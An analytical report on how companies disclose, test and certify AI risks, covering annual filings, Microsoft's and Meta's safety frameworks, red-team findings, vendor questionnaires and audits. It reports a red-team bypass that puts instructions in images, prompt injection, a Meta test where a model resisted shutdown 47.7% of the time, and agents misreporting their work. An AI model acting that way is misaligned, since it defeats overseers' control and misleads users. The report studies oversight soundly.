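Annual filings can omit risks that a company addresses elsewhere, so reading them alone can mislead. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the 2024 filings of ten technology firms, including Alphabet and Amazon, and found nothing about dangerous capabilities in any of them. Yet Google, which Alphabet owns, had published a frontier safety framework in May 2024, with thresholds for cyberattacks and for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. Amazon has also published a framework. Saeri and colleagues took their examples of dangerous capabilities from these two documents.

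Saeri and colleagues read more widely, but they excluded system cards and other documents about particular models. This was reasonable because they wanted to study how companies govern AI as a whole. However, a developer could have run and published a misalignment evaluation that their data does not count.

An acknowledgement is also weak evidence that a company has done anything about the risk. Under loss of privacy, the paper quotes a warning from Blackstone, an investment firm, that people might enter confidential information into AI tools, and a Microsoft report on a red team that checked whether a model would infer sensitive traits from people's voices. The model did so in 27% of test prompts, and in 0.4% after Microsoft added an instruction not to. Each counts as one acknowledgement, although only Microsoft described a test and a fix. Google's acknowledgement of misalignment was a remark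 in its 2024 framework that the framework might need additions to protect against models acting against humans.

The team also tried to record how companies responded to AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce these risks and 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a measure without naming any of the 24 risks. Companies so rarely linked a measure to a particular risk that the team gave up on matching the two.

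Companies also have legal reasons to mention risks, since an incomplete filing can lead to a lawsuit or a penalty. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk sections "inherently defensive". A company can follow its lawyers' advice and add a paragraph about biased outputs without testing for them.

Saeri and colleagues' sample did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, some of the most important developers, because they were not listed companies at the time. In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic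 or existential risks to humanity".

Readers disagreed about how much that warning meant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it contained little about risks to anyone but investors. Anthropic was already publishing evaluations of its models. A study of listed companies would now count it as acknowledging catastrophic risk, even if it had not changed its tests.

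Disclosure can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report emissions in their annual reports. But those companies had to publish a number that they could lower to look better, while a sentence admitting that misalignment is possible gives a company nothing to improve. Cybersecurity disclosures may be a closer comparison. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies wrote more about cyber risks after regulators issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved in quality.

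### What a better study would measure

A study of testing would follow individual product releases. For each failure mode, researchers would record whether anyone tested for it before release, how much staff time and computing the test took, what result would have counted as a failure, and whether the company changed or delayed the product. They would include unlisted developers and companies that build products on other firms' models, and ask which tests each company had left to its supplier. Records from before and after a new law or a scandal would help them tell whether testing for compliance and brand risk crowds out other testing or complements it.

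Most of these records are confidential. Saeri and colleagues suggest surveys and interviews, but companies may not want to take part. When the team emailed companies to ask whether it had missed any public documents, 16 of the 173 it reached replied. A regulator with the power to demand test records would probably obtain more of them.

Researchers could already use public material for a smaller study of whether general-purpose developers that acknowledge a risk are more likely to publish a test for it. The study could cover the 13 developers here and the unlisted ones. With so few companies, the answer would be rough, and it would leave out unpublished tests.

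## Corporate rulebooks at Microsoft and Meta

A company's internal rules can commit staff to testing in a way that a statement in an annual report does not, because they specify which failures to look for and who must approve the results. Microsoft and Meta each have one set of rules for everyday harms from their AI products and another for catastrophic harms from their most capable models.

### From principle to test at Microsoft

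Microsoft's main rulebook is its Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. The 2022 version set out 17 goals under six principles, such as fairness and accountability. Nobody can test "fairness" directly, but testers can compare error rates to check one of the goals, which was a similar quality of service for different demographic groups. Another goal required an impact assessment, in which a team considers early in development whom the system might affect and how.

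Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a rewritten Standard. The Standard has core requirements for every model, platform and application, and extra ones for cases such as frontier models, agents and emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft also analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws so that teams could meet legal requirements by following the Standard.

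At Microsoft, a product team first answers a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. The team then lists the risks, tests for them and adds safeguards, and reviewers check the results before release. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features this way between July 2025 and June 2026.

Microsoft also carried out more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. A product needs one if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides which patients get health care first would qualify. These reviews now help Microsoft spot products that laws may class as high-risk. But they began in 2019, before most AI laws existed, so compliance can't be the only reason for them.

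Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, went through the whole process. It needed a Sensitive Use review because it acts on a user's behalf. The reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified the main risks as harmful content, unreliable work, and attacks that get round the agent's safeguards or hide instructions in the material it reads. The product team built tests for these risks. It also made the agent ask for approval before sending or changing anything the user had not already authorised, and refuse to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released the agent to early users in March 2026 and more widely in June. In its account, Microsoft says the agent resisted attacks better but gives no scores or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how good the results had to be.

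The initial list of risks strongly influences what companies test. For the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, the developers' main concerns were violence, nudity and child safety. They tested MAI-Image-1 without filters, then with filters, then with prompts designed to get past the filters. In a final check on child safety, they found that the model sometimes added children when the prompt hadn't mentioned any, such as in a picture of people on a trampoline. They made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

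Bias was not among the main concerns, although Microsoft's red team had previously tested another image generator for it. The company may also have tested these two models for bias, since its central testing platform includes benchmarks on how fairly a model represents people. But the development team's most detailed published work was on the failures at the top of its list.

### What Microsoft's red team found

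*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. The team works with the company's Office of Responsible AI to define categories of harmful content, such as hate speech, self-harm and child abuse, in line with the Standard. The team also looks for ordinary security flaws.

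For each operation, the team describes the system, the person the testers are imitating, the method of attack, the weakness and the resulting harm. The team starts with the harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The imitated person can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. In one operation, testers played chatbot users who were grieving or thinking about self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

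Other operations did involve attackers. One vision model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. The team also connected a language model to speech software and got it to act as an automated phone scammer. A video-processing product had an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. Updating and isolating the component fixed the problem.

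Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and that testers should consider the whole product as well as the model. The same model poses much greater risks when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories. They also find that language models can handle simple checks, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but that human experts must judge answers about medicine, cyberattacks or weapons.

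The paper offers some evidence on whether one kind of testing crowds out another. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security, and since then it has increasingly tested for harmful content. Security's smaller share needn't mean fewer security tests, because the total has grown so much, with more than 100 operations in 2025 alone by Microsoft's count. The team also built PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates attacks and scores the replies, which it can use to test for many kinds of failure. As in the model based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's work, shared tools reduce the work of adding other tests. However, Microsoft's totals don't separate out dangerous-capability or misalignment evaluations, so those could have grown more slowly than the rest.

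The red team looks for problems, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues listed as an open question how to probe models for persuasion, deception and self-replication. The team had well-developed categories for offensive content by then, but was less sure how to look for some of the failures that matter most for misalignment.

### Microsoft's frontier framework

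Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft first tests a model's general skills, such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, during and after pre-training, after later training, and again before deployment. Only if the model does well do evaluators test it directly for the dangerous capabilities, using extra training or tools to try to bring out its full ability.

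This saves specialists from testing every small model, but a narrow model trained on biology might do badly on the general tests and still be dangerous. Microsoft plans to make the first stage more direct as tests improve.

After the second stage, Microsoft rates the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. For biological weapons, for example, the rating is high if the model gives someone with a general science education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known threat. Microsoft must then add safeguards and test again until the rating falls to medium or low. Microsoft says in the framework that it will pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough. The Executive Officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision and must consider whether the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

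Only three of the five capabilities have these thresholds. For the other two, loss of control and harmful manipulation, Microsoft is still researching how to test models and how much risk to accept. The framework's first version, from February 2025, listed neither. The change log attributes the 2026 update to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to laws in New York and California, but Microsoft says the changes did not reflect shifts in operational policy. The new rules therefore seem to have led the company to name two serious failures for which it has not yet published thresholds.

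The two rulebooks overlap. The Standard includes the frontier requirements as a special case, and the same central teams help test both frontier models and ordinary products. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the frontier framework. A model that passes the weapons tests and receives a low risk rating under the frontier framework must still meet the company's general responsible-AI requirements before release.

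One gap involves other companies' models. Microsoft runs the frontier tests on models that frontier AI laws cover and on models it retrains with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If a Copilot product used another developer's model with little or no retraining, Microsoft would probably review the product but leave the weapons tests to that developer.

Outsiders may also struggle to see the results. In the framework, Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, for a reasoning model built in-house, contains no such classification and refers readers to a technical paper for the safety evaluations.

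### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the story carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document was more than 200 pages long and defined the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

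Meta's document gave specific examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, whereas Microsoft's Standard begins with principles. Meta's document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Other rules barred chatbots from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice with phrases such as "I recommend". The rules also banned hate speech but allowed chatbots to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Chatbots could invent a damaging story about a living person if they added that it was untrue. Some of these rules look like attempts to limit Meta's legal exposure, though the story does not give the company's reasons.

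Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Other passages that Reuters had questioned remained in place, and Meta would not share the revised document.

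Two US senators wrote to Meta. Hawley (2025) announced an investigation and demanded every version of the document, partly to find out who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force. Markey called the passage's inclusion inexplicable and urged the company to keep minors off its chatbots.

We would expect a company that was simply managing brand risk to be strictest about children, but Meta was not, even though any of the people who approved the document could have predicted the headlines. A company can therefore misjudge what will damage its reputation, even when it has obvious reasons to protect it and has lawyers and policy staff checking its rules.

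The episode also shows a weakness in testing against written rules. If Meta's testers used its list of acceptable replies as an answer key, a chatbot that flirted with a child would have passed, however many times they ran the test. The story includes no test records, so we don't know whether they did. But Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, confirms that the company's content safety policy defines what counts as a violation when it tests a model's resistance to jailbreaks.

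### Meta's frontier framework

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company applied to Muse Spark, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta added the section on loss of control in this version. To be included, a risk must meet four criteria:

- Testers can identify and simulate a way for it to happen.
- It would do devastating harm on a large scale.
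- It could not happen at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI.
- Its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Meta leaves harms that build up gradually, or that people can partly repair, to its other safety processes. A chatbot that flirts with children would not meet the second criterion, and probably not the fourth.

Under Meta's framework, a model is high-risk if its release could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophes the framework describes. Meta can release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating, and they can demand more tests or safeguards before approving a release. The thresholds are qualitative, so these officers have to judge what counts as a substantial contribution.

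Muse Spark reached the high threshold for chemical and biological risks. It answered questions about laboratory work much better than human experts, and Meta could not rule out that the model would help someone build a weapon. The company added safeguards, and the finished product then refused 98% of one set of questions about dangerous biology. The two officers approved the release on the basis that the remaining risk was moderate or lower.

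In a loss-of-control test, Muse Spark took harmful actions, for example to resist being shut down, 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta still rated the risk as moderate or lower because the model seemed unable to defeat safety tests or evade monitoring, and because its chatbot did not yet work as this kind of agent. That decision may well be right, but it shows how much depends on the officers' judgment even when the rules set a threshold for a failure.

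Meta published much less about content safety. It tested the chatbot in many languages and categories of harm, and set internal thresholds "informed by competitive benchmark systems", but gave no figures. If those thresholds mainly require Meta to keep up with its competitors, they protect it from being the worst company in the news, but parents can't use them to learn how often the chatbot still fails. Such thresholds would fit closely with Power's account of blame, since a manager can more easily defend a result that matches everyone else's.

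### Who can stop a release

The two companies' rules cover the same failures in quite different ways.

| Failure | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Published thresholds; Executive Officers or their delegates decide | Published thresholds; Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk decide |
| Loss of control | In the frontier framework, but with no threshold yet | Published threshold; the same two officers decide |
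| Large-scale manipulation | In the frontier framework, but with no threshold yet | The frontier framework covers large-scale scams |
| Harmful chats with children | Sensitive Interactions Policy and product review | Content rules and unpublished internal thresholds |
| Leaked personal data | Product and security reviews | Tested for Muse Spark outside the frontier framework |
| Unequal treatment | Sensitive Use review if it could affect life opportunities | General review of new launches |

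Microsoft and Meta both back their principles on everyday failures with reviews. Microsoft's reviewers check that teams have dealt with the risks before a release, and Meta requires a risk review for every new launch. Neither company has published a limit on these failures that a product must not exceed. Microsoft counts its reviews, but those counts do not show how many products it delayed or rejected.

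On a deliberately pessimistic privacy measure, Muse Spark revealed 78.3% of users' personal details in at least one inappropriate setting, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.4. The test involved tasks that Meta's chatbot did not yet perform, which gave Meta a reason to release the model despite the result. But even if the chatbot begins to perform them, no privacy threshold in Meta's frontier framework would stop its release. That decision would fall to Meta's other reviews, which may have stricter rules that Meta has not published.

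### Specialists and the gaps between them

The best reason to keep two sets of rules is that the tests need different experts. Biologists can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen, but they have no special knowledge of how a chatbot should talk to a grieving teenager. Microsoft also argues that many everyday harms depend on the product, the country and its laws, while the frontier framework covers what a model can do. Microsoft gives bias as an example of a risk that companies building on a model will probably need to test for themselves.

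Separate rules can also keep routine work from crowding out serious tests. Microsoft reviews thousands of features a year, and those reviews could easily take up all the time of a few weapons experts. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on splitting jobs would support giving these experts their own budget and their own authority over a release.

The main criticism is that some failures fit neither set of rules. Suppose a chatbot gradually makes a million lonely teenagers dependent on it. Each conversation might pass a content filter, and Meta's frontier criteria would probably exclude the harm because it builds up slowly. On paper, both sets of Microsoft's rules address the problem. Its Sensitive Interactions Policy requires teams to help users avoid emotional entanglement, and its frontier framework includes manipulation at scale, though without a threshold.

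These rules could also miss an agent that hides its own mistakes. A false report about one refund, for example, is too minor to count as a loss of control, and a content filter would not catch it. Microsoft gives customers tools to check whether an agent stayed on task and used its software correctly, but leaves it to customers to run those checks. Meta tested Muse Spark for honesty and found low rates of deception. It did some of this testing outside its frontier framework, where the officers' published thresholds do not apply.

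The worst failure here, Meta's rule about children, had plenty of owners, and they approved it. Better coordination between the content and frontier teams might not have helped, because the rule itself was wrong and it took journalists to get it changed. Meta's frontier framework may be a partial remedy because it commits the company to publish a description of how its frontier models should behave and to test whether they do. If that description covers conversations with children, outsiders will be able to object to a bad rule without first obtaining a confidential document.

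## Questionnaires and certificates that buyers ask for

Microsoft and Meta write their own rules, so they decide which failures those rules cover. A buyer can ask a supplier for more and refuse to sign a contract without it. For example, an airline buying a customer-service agent might send the software company a vendor questionnaire and ask for an audit report. The software company could lose the sale if its answers are poor, so a leak that would mainly harm the airline and its passengers becomes a risk to the supplier too. Whether this leads to more testing depends on which failures buyers ask about and what answers they accept.

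### Which failures buyers ask about

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, questions suppliers whose products have generative AI features that it can't switch off. The October 2025 version of the ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) has 53 questions. Some fit more than one subject, but they divide roughly like this:

| Subject | Questions | Example, in brief |
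|---|---|---|
| Bias and unequal treatment | 12 | Did the evaluation consider race, sex, age and disability? |
| Privacy and data leaks | 12 | Has anyone tried to measure leaks of training data? |
| Sources of training data, including copyright | 11 | Did the creators of the content receive payment? |
| General documentation, audits and safeguards | 8 | Is there a model card or system card? |
| Security and logs | 4 | Has a red team tested the generative AI features? |
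| Environmental impact | 4 | How much CO2 did developing the system emit? |
| Inaccurate or invented answers | 2 | What documents cover the system's tendency to make things up? |
| Dangerous capabilities, deception or unauthorised actions by agents | 0 | None |

The questions on bias are the most demanding. The ACLU asks who ran each evaluation, whether they had financial ties to the developer, which data and measures they used, and whether they ran it before or after deployment. It also asks whether anyone changed or withdrew the product as a result, and whether the ACLU could request further tests. A supplier that has a fairness policy but has never run a test would struggle to answer these questions.

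Some of the questions are about harms that would never affect the ACLU itself, such as the effect of data centres on Indigenous communities. Between June and October 2025, the ACLU added environmental impact to the issues listed in its introduction. Buyers can therefore use their purchasing power to support causes they care about, such as civil rights in the ACLU's case. The ACLU does not ask whether a product could help someone build a weapon, but a supplier might still send relevant test results, because the ACLU asks for system cards and red-teaming reports, and the largest model developers cover weapons in theirs.

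FS-ISAC, a group through which financial companies share information about cyber threats, published a vendor questionnaire that gets longer as the risk to the bank rises. Under its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), staff first rate a planned use from 1 to 3 in five areas, including the use of confidential data and how far the product connects to the rest of the business. The highest of the five ratings sets the level of questioning. Level 1 suits research or education and covers basics such as privacy notices and which underlying model the product uses. Level 2 adds questions on model validation and legal compliance. Level 3 is for products that write to customers or run critical processes, and adds questions on subjects such as data retention and change management. Banks can move questions between levels.

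This is a sensible way for a bank to spend its time, but it ties the questions closely to company risk. A model could help a hacker just as much whether the bank uses it for internal research or for letters to customers, yet the bank would ask far more about it in the second case. None of FS-ISAC's seven categories of questions is specifically about misuse or deception. They cover general information, privacy, security, technical integration, model training and validation, the supplier's own suppliers, and law.

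Universities and technology companies often use shared forms, which saves suppliers from answering each buyer separately. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, or HECVAT, covers cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance. The University of Massachusetts system requires every supplier of AI products to submit one. SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing the forms, reports in its guide *HECVAT 4.0* (2025) that 32 of the 321 questions are about AI and 69 are about privacy. Suppliers answer the AI questions only if they use AI or plan to within 12 months.

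SaltyCloud lists 22 topics from the AI questions. Eight concern training data or the university's own data. Three concern what an LLM can do through other software: limits on its privileges, human approval for sensitive actions, and restrictions on the tools it can call. None of the 22 is about dangerous capabilities or deception.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a form on which suppliers assess themselves, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). It has questions for each control, meaning each policy, procedure or technical measure a supplier should have. The controls come from the group's AI Controls Matrix, according to its *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025). Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the titles of all 243 controls in an earlier version of the matrix. Of these controls, 21 cover encryption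 and one covers keeping desks clear. Two titles mention agents, one mentions bias, and none mentions dangerous capabilities or deception.

Buyers who use HECVAT or the Alliance's form ask about unauthorised actions by agents, at least through questions about permissions. They have good reason to, since an agent with too much access could delete or leak their records. It is more surprising that the forms leave out deception, because an agent that reports a refund it never made also harms the buyer. One likely reason is that the forms grew out of security reviews, in which staff look for outsiders getting in and data getting out, and an agent misreporting its own work involves neither.

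Other public buyers have similar priorities. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* includes a supplier supplement focused on transparency, bias testing, security and training data. GovRAMP, which helps governments check the security of cloud services, suggests asking how long a supplier keeps data and whether administrators can turn off AI features without losing the rest of the product.

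### Asking for a policy or a result

The subject of a question matters less if the buyer will accept an assurance as the answer. If the airline asks, "Do you test the agent for false promises?", the software company can truthfully say yes after an afternoon of casual testing. The airline would learn much more by asking how many of the last 1,000 test conversations contained a refund promise that its rules forbid, and how many such conversations would have stopped the release. To answer that, the supplier must have run a test, recorded the result and set a threshold for release.

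The ACLU comes closest to this, asking in seven of its 53 questions for copies of analyses, audits or performance records, for example on data leaks and bias. These include any red-teaming analyses, though a supplier that can't provide them may explain why instead. The ACLU also asks suppliers what evidence supports their answers, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any test. The Cloud Security Alliance asks suppliers to justify their answers with evidence too, but the evidence may only concern a process, as with its sample question, "Are audit policies reviewed annually?"

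A buyer can also show suppliers what a good answer looks like. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) gives examples of weak and strong answers. In a weak answer on training data, the supplier says that the model learned from a massive and diverse dataset. In a strong answer on risks, the supplier admits that the product might invent policy details in emails to students, or write worse summaries for people whose first language isn't English, and then names the safeguards, such as a person checking every output. The strong answer would be far more useful to a buyer than a promise of responsible AI, though it gives no error rate.

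Answering questionnaires also takes time that a supplier could spend on testing. If the software company has one security engineer, nobody runs tests while that engineer spends a week on forms. Common forms such as HECVAT should reduce the time lost, because the supplier can reuse most of its answers. Questionnaires could also lead to more testing, if a difficult question embarrasses the supplier into running a test for the first time. Buyers couldn't see either effect in the forms, so they would need to ask when and why the supplier ran each test.

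### What suppliers write back

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how suppliers respond to the AI FactSheet, a form from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies. The form has 23 open-ended questions on subjects such as a product's purpose, training data and performance, and suppliers must complete one to join the coalition. The researchers read 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

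Two of the researchers scored the forms from 1, for little or no relevant information, to 3, for substantial information. Suppliers did best at explaining what a product was for and where it might not work, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. Twenty-two scored 1 on training data. One supplier mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what was in them.

Their answers on testing were no better. Twenty-one suppliers reported no performance results, although 18 of these named a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, without describing the test. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so agencies could not compare products. When asked about performance, one supplier reported that its product cut the time to write a report by 70 to 90%, which might be useful to a city but does not measure how often the reports are wrong.

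The interviews suggest three explanations. The first is marketing. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, where suppliers hoped potential customers would find them. Second, suppliers worried about competitors, who can often use public-records laws to obtain what a company sends to an American government agency. One supplier feared that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Third, many suppliers build on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on.

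A supplier that worries about competitors may have run careful tests and kept the results private, so we cannot conclude that the 21 products whose forms lacked results were untested. The suppliers in the sample had also chosen to take part in a coalition on responsible AI and may have been more open than suppliers in general. If so, a typical supplier would disclose even less.

The coalition's checks did little to improve suppliers' responses, because it reviewed forms mainly for completeness and left each agency to judge the quality of the answers. Suppliers therefore had a clear reason to fill in every box but much less reason to run new tests. Some agencies also lack technical staff and would struggle to interpret better answers.

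Kuehnert and colleagues still found the form useful for starting a conversation. For instance, one supplier wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, so an agency could ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. A city privacy specialist described a supplier that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. The researchers recommend that agencies follow up on the answers and combine the form with independent audits, pilots or their own tests. They also advise the coalition not to certify a product based on its form alone.

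A private conversation may produce franker answers than a public form, but other buyers and researchers can't learn from it. As a compromise, suppliers could publish a short summary of each test and give buyers the full results in confidence.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 certify

Buyers who can't judge technical answers often ask for a certificate or audit report instead. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies use SOC 2 and ISO standards as a rough sign of a well-run supplier, partly because no equally familiar certificate exists for bias or a model's behaviour.

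In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant evaluates a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security. The company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

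For the airline's agent, the auditor might inspect records and interview staff to check that only authorised engineers can change the refund tool and that the company removes access when someone leaves. These checks make some leaks less likely, but the auditor would not normally send the agent thousands of refund requests and count its false promises. Processing integrity, the most relevant category here, is optional, and even when it is included, the auditor assesses the company's controls over processing rather than measuring the model's honesty.

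ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard specifically for AI. To earn a certificate, an organisation must have an AI management system, meaning policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI's risks. It must assess those risks and the effects on people, check its own performance, and correct problems. An outside certification body then audits the system.

However, the standard doesn't limit how often an agent may give a wrong answer. Suppose two suppliers each test their agents on 1,000 refund conversations. One accepts up to five false promises and the other up to 50. Both could follow their procedures, record the results and pass the audit, although passengers would fare much worse with the second. Either supplier could also leave deception out of its risk assessment if it could justify this to the auditor.

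A management system can still lead to better testing. It makes someone responsible for each risk, and a company that has to record its decisions will find it harder to ignore a failed test. The logs it keeps for auditors may also help its testers. But a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether the company used the system to improve its testing.

SqlDBM, which sells database design software, shows how a general security audit can substitute for an audit of AI. On its support page, the company answers a question about whether its AI has been independently audited by saying that its SOC 2 compliance covers the whole platform, including the AI components, and that its cloud provider has its own certificates. It says it plans AI-specific penetration testing but gives no date. SqlDBM has also assessed risks such as inaccurate output and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in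 the material a model reads, and it offers the documents to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Careful buyers could request these documents, but a buyer in a hurry might accept SOC 2 as sufficient.

### Compliance in place of published tests

The 2025 AI Agent Index suggests that many suppliers of business software present safety this way. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as evaluations, safeguards and known incidents. They found nothing in 66% of cases for the 13 enterprise agents, which businesses use to automate work, compared with 44% for the 12 chat agents.

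The enterprise suppliers defined safety mainly through compliance and data security, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published system cards on misuse, autonomy and catastrophic risks. Four agents had a safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model inside it, and these three companies made all four.

Business customers are more likely than users of free chatbots to demand a SOC 2 report, so the pattern fits the idea that suppliers produce the evidence their buyers request. It doesn't show that compliance work reduced the suppliers' other testing. The three developers also train their own models, have more money and face more public attention, any of which could explain why they publish more. Enterprise suppliers may also share test results with customers privately.

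Buyers also have to do more of the safety work themselves. Seven of the 13 enterprise products offered safeguards that customers could set up, but had no published information on isolating the agent from other systems. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, asks for a person's approval by default, but agents that start automatically can act without it. A customer who relies on HubSpot's certificates could easily overlook that setting, which determines what the agent can do unsupervised.

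### Certificates that require tests

Some newer standards have auditors check testing as well as policies. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors choose a sample of a developer's models and confirm that each went through adversarial testing, privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release. They also check that the developer regularly uses red teams to look for "excessive agency", which means an AI system has more permissions or freedom than its task needs, and they verify that the findings led to better safeguards.

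This makes the Alliance's audit much more demanding than its control titles suggest. An auditor who follows the guidelines could find that a developer has a red-teaming policy but no red team. Auditors must still use their professional judgment, and the guidelines set no maximum rate for harmful actions. The Alliance also accepts SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports as evidence of independent assessment, so a developer may get credit for the same certificate twice.

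HITRUST, which certifies information security, includes AI red-teaming in its AI security certification. A supplier would need to show that it had looked for ways to attack its system. Because the certificate is for security, the airline couldn't use it to judge whether the agent treats passengers equally.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers a wider range of failures and connects them to insurance. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Outside testers try to make the agent produce harmful or invented answers, leak data or misuse its tools, and they repeat the tests at least every three months. Suppliers must also have safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and catastrophic harm. Early adopters include ElevenLabs, which makes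 voice agents, and UiPath, which makes automation software. Companies that volunteer for a new standard probably have more confidence in their products than most, so their success would be weak evidence of how the rest of the market would perform.

Insurance gives someone other than the supplier a financial interest in accurate tests. Suppose the airline's agent handles 10 million conversations a year and each false promise leads to a $500 claim. If the agent makes one false promise in every 100,000 conversations, the insurer can expect to pay $50,000 a year. If the true rate is one in 1,000, that rises to $5 million. An insurer that set its price after reading a policy document could lose a lot of money, so it has good reason to demand a proper test and to repeat it when the supplier changes the model.

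The same reasoning shows which tests insurers will neglect. An insurer gains nothing from measuring a harm that its policy excludes. It also gains little from learning how far a disaster would exceed the policy's limit, since it pays no more than that limit. Trout acknowledged that most existing policies almost certainly exclude some of the main ways an AI catastrophe could happen. Standards such as AIUC-1 can still require safeguards against these events, but no one would learn from claims whether the safeguards were adequate. The startup also has competing interests because it both writes the standard and arranges insurance. Strict tests help it avoid bad customers, but easier tests would bring in more customers overall.

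A certificate of this kind gives the airline better evidence about false promises and misused tools than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 does. The evidence would be better still if buyers could see the failure rates, because an agent that barely passed may hold the same certificate as one that passed easily.

### When a buyer can leave a risk to the developer

A buyer might reply that it has no reason to ask about biological weapons. The airline has no biologists, can't test a model with its safeguards off, and would learn little by repeating the developer's tests. The Agent Index partly supports this. Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models, since nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini. One thorough evaluation of each model would serve thousands of buyers, and a questionnaire full of weapons questions could waste everyone's time.

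This only works if the developer has run the tests. A buyer can check fairly easily by asking which model and version a product uses and reading the developer's system card. FS-ISAC already asks for the underlying model in its basic questions, and the ACLU asks for a system card. But the answer may soon be out of date. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different developers, and a supplier may change the model without being asked. Developers also differ in what they publish. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a published safety framework, though the others may have had internal ones.

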